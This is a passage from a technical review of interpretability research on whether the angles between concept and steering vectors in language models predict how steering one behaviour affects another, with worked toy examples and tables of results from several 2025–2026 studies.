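However, the output depends on what the later layers do with the new activation. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one per concept, and a later layer adds half of the first number to the second whenever the first is positive. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but steering the activation (0, 1) by (2, 0) gives (2, 1), and the later layer then raises the second number from 1 to 2. The effect goes only one way, since steering the second concept never changes the first.

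Concepts with similar directions can also fail to interact. Suppose concepts A and B have directions a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the model expresses B in proportion to 0.6 times the activation's first coordinate minus 0.8 times its second. A step of length 1 along b raises this quantity by 0.6, but a step of the same length along a changes it by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

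*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that a cross-effect test can detect a relation that researchers have put into a model. Before fine-tuning, steering Qwen3.5 9B towards one behaviour never produced a second behaviour at any layer or strength tested, although the second behaviour's own vector could produce it. After fine-tuning had coupled the two, steering towards the first also produced the second. Each condition had only ten questions with one answer each, but the complete absence of the effect before fine-tuning makes a clear baseline.

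### Cases where the angle does predict interference

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested emotion vectors in a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Steering with some of the vectors produced a different emotion from the intended one, and the cosines between vectors explain which. For a fair comparison, the study computed each emotion's vector twice, from separate groups of five speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two happiness vectors had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. For sadness, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. This margin was larger for the emotions whose vectors produced the intended emotion than for those whose vectors did not.

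The study also shows that cosine similarity can easily exaggerate such a relation. When all the vectors came from the same ten speakers, about a third of the similarity between two emotions was due to the vectors sharing speakers.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that the angles between concepts' representations predict where models make mistakes on tasks that combine several concepts. Most of the similarity measures it tested worked in most settings. We would expect this from the interference that superposition causes, but that interference isn't quite the same as a cross-effect, because a model may confuse two concepts it has to handle together even if neither brings about the other.

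### Cross-effects between 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tests the geometric reading most directly. Ong and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for 67 chatbot behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and taking the initiative, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. The researchers steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text fluent, and collected four answers per strength to each of 96 prompts. The language model Gemma 4 31B rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in the resulting table of cross-effects is the slope of one behaviour's rating against the steering strength of one vector.

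Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant cross-effect, and the median size of these effects was 0.20–0.25 points over the range of strengths. In a small control experiment, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points.

For many pairs, the effect depended on which of the two behaviours was steered. Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure can predict this difference, because it gives the same value whichever behaviour is steered. If one effect is +0.3 and the other −0.3, the best single prediction for both is 0.

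Ong and colleagues then checked how well the cosine predicted the cross-effects of behaviours left out of the fitting. They also tried several variants, such as whitening the vectors first. The upper part of the table gives the share of variance explained, and the lower part gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of steering with a new vector.

| Prediction based on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
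|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of variance explained* | | | |
| Cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Best variant of the cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| *Rank correlation* | | | |
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Propagation to a later layer | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effects of the other vectors | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Effects of the closest other vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Measurement noise can't account for such low figures, because tables built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73–0.86 with each other. The best variant also differed between models, so an analyst would have to measure the cross-effects to know which one to use. Much of the improvement from whitening in the Gemma models came from a single component the vectors shared. After Ong and colleagues removed it, the whitened cosine explained 0.5% of the variance in the smaller model and 3% in the larger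 one.

The propagation method treats the two behaviours differently. It uses A's steering vector a, a linear probe r that detects B a few layers later, and a matrix W that approximates how the layers in between change an activation:

predicted effect of A on B = (Wa) · r

Ong and colleagues fitted W and r to unsteered text. Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The improvement is consistent with the difference between reading and writing vectors, since A's vector is used to change the text and B's is used only to detect the result.

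The best predictions, in the last row of the table, came from copying the measured effects of the other vector with the highest cosine. Averaging over all the other vectors did much worse, so choosing a close one must help. A high cosine therefore does suggest that two vectors have similar effects on other behaviours, even though it does little to predict how one vector affects the other's behaviour. This evidence covers only each vector's closest neighbour, not pairs with a moderate cosine.

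The behaviours aren't very distinct. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the cross-effects. For example, an answer that takes more initiative will often contain more examples, however similar the vectors for those two concepts are. But response length explains at most 19% of the effects, and roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the dominant pattern was removed.

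The ratings are a weaker part of the evidence. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the researchers' own standard for only four of the behaviours.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, came to a similar conclusion with a different measure. They represented each behaviour by two directions instead of one and measured the overlap between the planes these span. If the angles between two planes have the cosines σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap is

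(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2

They then removed one behaviour's directions from the activations and measured the effect on another behaviour. In six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, high overlap helped identify pairs that could interact, but it didn't reliably predict the strength of the effect, which was weak for some pairs with high overlap and strong for some with low overlap. The effects were also asymmetric. Behaviours whose directions lay close to those behind the model's final decision tended to influence the others more. Neither the overlap nor a cosine between the two behaviours takes this into account.

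Similarity is an equally limited guide when researchers steer a model through its prompt instead of its activations. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) prompted eight models to answer in 13 styles and measured how each style affected the others. The similarity between the style names explained an average of 12.9% of the variance in these effects.

### Making the directions perpendicular

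If overlap caused the cross-effects, removing it should stop them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The original vectors overlapped substantially, and one of their methods adjusts all five together until every pair is exactly perpendicular. They steered two models up and down along each trait, and GPT-4o mini rated the personality in the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the absolute difference in ratings between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five traits.

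| Model and vectors | Intended trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B, perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Making the vectors perpendicular hardly reduced the side effects and made the text less fluent. Steering Llama towards openness still lowered neuroticism by 3.0 points, slightly more than it raised openness (2.9).

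Some of this may come from how the answers were rated. A warm, calm answer can count as both more agreeable and less neurotic, so a judge may score one change in the text as two. The last column also shows the largest of four side effects, so it is higher than a typical one. But both issues apply equally to the original vectors, so they don't explain why removing the overlap made so little difference.

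Making directions perpendicular does sometimes help. Erogullari and colleagues got cleaner edits from their orthogonalised "necktie" vector, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* mentions another study in which penalising overlap reduced interference between features. Removing overlap seems to work when the overlap is an accident of the examples, but it can't undo a connection that the model makes in its later layers.

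### Representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed such a connection inside a model. If r and v are perpendicular and have length 1, removing v from an activation leaves the score on r unchanged:

r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h

This holds only at the layer where the removal takes place. Wollschläger and colleagues found two perpendicular directions in Gemma 2 2B and removed one of them while the model ran. In later layers, the activations then aligned less with the other direction too, and the same happened in reverse when they removed the other direction instead. The toy model with the added half shows how this can happen. Removing the first number from (2, 1) leaves the second at 1 in the later layer, which would otherwise have raised it to 2 by adding half of the first.

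They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions r and v are *representationally independent* if removing either one doesn't change how strongly the activations align with the other at any of the layers considered. If h is the ordinary activation at a layer and h₋ᵥ is the activation there when v has been removed throughout the network, the condition is

cos(h, r) = cos(h₋ᵥ, r) at every layer

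and the same with r and v exchanged. Because it compares activations after each layer, it covers indirect effects as well as direct overlap. Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for directions that come close to meeting it, and found several. Independent directions do exist, then, but a cosine of zero isn't enough to identify them.

A test of this condition covers only the last token of each prompt that researchers run, here 128 prompts of one kind. It also measures activations rather than output, so two representationally independent directions can still influence the same behaviour. For an auditor, the cross-effect on the text is more relevant.

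### Independence and disjointness

Tests on real behaviours leave some doubt about what the concepts are and whether they were already related. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two properties occurred together, for example by making most of the science sentences positive. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

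Judged by what they detect, the SAE features looked well separated. Most responded to only one of the four concepts, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that best matched each value of a concept, such as "science", set it to five times its highest normal activity and used probes at the last layer to measure what changed. They define

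selectivity = effect on the feature's own concept / sum of its effects on the other concepts

A second score, *independence*, compares the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept with the effects of the other concepts' features on it. A perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 for selectivity and from 0.23 to 0.76 for independence, depending on the model and the SAE.

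Each side effect is smaller than these scores suggest, because the sum runs over many effects. If it covers every value of the other three concepts, it has seven to nine terms, and a selectivity of 0.5 means that a typical side effect is 22–29% as large as the intended effect. That is still far from independent control, even though the features were supposed to represent unrelated concepts. The side effects were similar whether the correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so that correlation alone doesn't explain them.

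Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. They call two features *disjoint* if they act on separate subspaces and don't interact, in which case the effects should add up:

effect of both together = effect of the one + effect of the other

This held almost exactly. The sums explained at least 98% of the variance in the combined effects.

The effects of two features can be additive even when the features are poorly selective. Suppose one feature raises the model's score for "science" by 4 and its score for "positive" by 1, while another raises "positive" by 3 and "science" by 2. Steering with both raises "science" by 6 and "positive" by 4, so the effects are additive even though each feature changes both concepts. If the features interacted, steering with both would have an extra effect, such as raising "science" by 9 instead of 6. Disjointness rules out this extra effect,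 but not each feature's side effect on the other concept.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two features occupy separate subspaces doesn't establish that they are independent. The experiment supports this conclusion better than it supports the claim that the subspaces are separate, because additive effects are weak evidence of separateness. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, any two vectors have additive effects, even if they point in almost the same direction.

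Two choices may have made the side effects larger. The researchers used five times the highest normal activity, which is far outside what the model ordinarily processes. They also chose features by how well they detect a concept, and Arad and colleagues found that such features are often poor at producing it. The measurements come from probes rather than generated text.

### Vectors that group concepts and vectors that drive answers

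A cosine could accurately reflect the model's concepts and still fail to predict its behaviour if the parts of the network that organise concepts aren't the parts that produce answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for both sets of parts in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B). They tested seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", for the model to continue. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

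Attention in each layer consists of many *heads*, each of which adds an update to the residual stream. To find the heads that most affect the answers, Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed a relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the outputs of the heads that raised this probability most is called a *function vector*.

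To find heads that group prompts by concept, Opiełka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for all pairs of prompts. A head scored high if its outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a "concept vector", but it isn't a CAV, because it comes from selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream and is computed without a contrast set.

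The two searches found almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. The top five heads from each search did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top twenty had between zero and four in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for prompts of the same question type had an average cosine of 0.90, whatever the relation, while those for the same relation in different formats were nearly perpendicular. Comparing function vectors would therefore mostly reveal how the prompts were laid out. The 0.90 may be partly because Opiełka and colleagues did not subtract what all the prompts in a format share.

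The format-independent vectors do have some influence. Opiełka and colleagues steered the models on ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of one relation with English-to-French translations. One prompt ended with "salty", which Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added an "antonym" vector from each format.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Format-independent vector |
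|---|---|---|
| Open question, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open question, French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms ("su" is the start of "sucré"), and the one from multiple-choice prompts made it start an answer option. The format-independent vector promoted the English antonym every time. Across the relations and models, it usually had smaller effects than the function vector when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when they differed.

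The format-independent vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these vectors can strengthen a relation that is already present but can't introduce one, whereas function vectors can. The researchers don't know whether the two sets of heads work together or whether the format-independent heads are only a backup. Their search also required heads to group all seven relations at once, so it could have missed heads that specialise in one.

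### Measuring relations by intervention

Researchers can look for the parts of the network that carry a relation and check whether changing them changes the answer as the relation predicts, rather than inferring the relation from an angle. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at every layer. For a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", they selected the five most active features at each token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activities over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed connected groups, or *components*. Some represented a concept, such as China, and others a relation, such as "capital city".

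Deng and colleagues tested the components by swapping them. Setting the China features to zero and strengthening the Nigeria features should change the answer from Beijing to Abuja. Replacing "capital city" with "language" should change Beijing to Chinese, and making both swaps should give English, Nigeria's official language. The table shows how often the model gave the predicted answer. The last column is the rate expected for both swaps together if each succeeded or failed independently.

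| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped | Expected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

For countries, the two swaps hardly interfered with each other. In translation, the combined rate was 10 points below the expected rate, so they interfered somewhat. The verb task exceeded its expected rate only because the successes were concentrated in a few relations. Swapping in "first letter" worked 81% of the time, while swapping in "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Deng and colleagues think that such broad relations may depend more on attention heads than on a specialised group of features.

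Using only the most influential feature for each country and relation, instead of a group of features, lowered the success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. A single direction therefore missed part of what the model used, even for a concept as well defined as a country.

Unlike a cosine, the swaps also capture the direction of a relation. The relation "capital city" leads from China to Beijing, and the test checks that step. But the swaps don't give a number for how closely two concepts are associated, so they can't replace the cosine in a study of bias without further work. They also require a predictable right answer, which "doctor" and "male" don't have.

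Deng and colleagues chose and combined the components by hand, with different rules for different tasks, partly because the features' labels were unreliable. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. The tasks were also small, with 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs. However, the test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components, so the high rates for countries don't depend on one phrasing.

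Deng and colleagues also checked for side effects by removing components and testing the model on other questions. Removing the country components left its accuracy at 100% on other facts about countries and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Removing the verb components lowered accuracy on all three tasks to 63–73%, so those components evidently did more than handle verbs.
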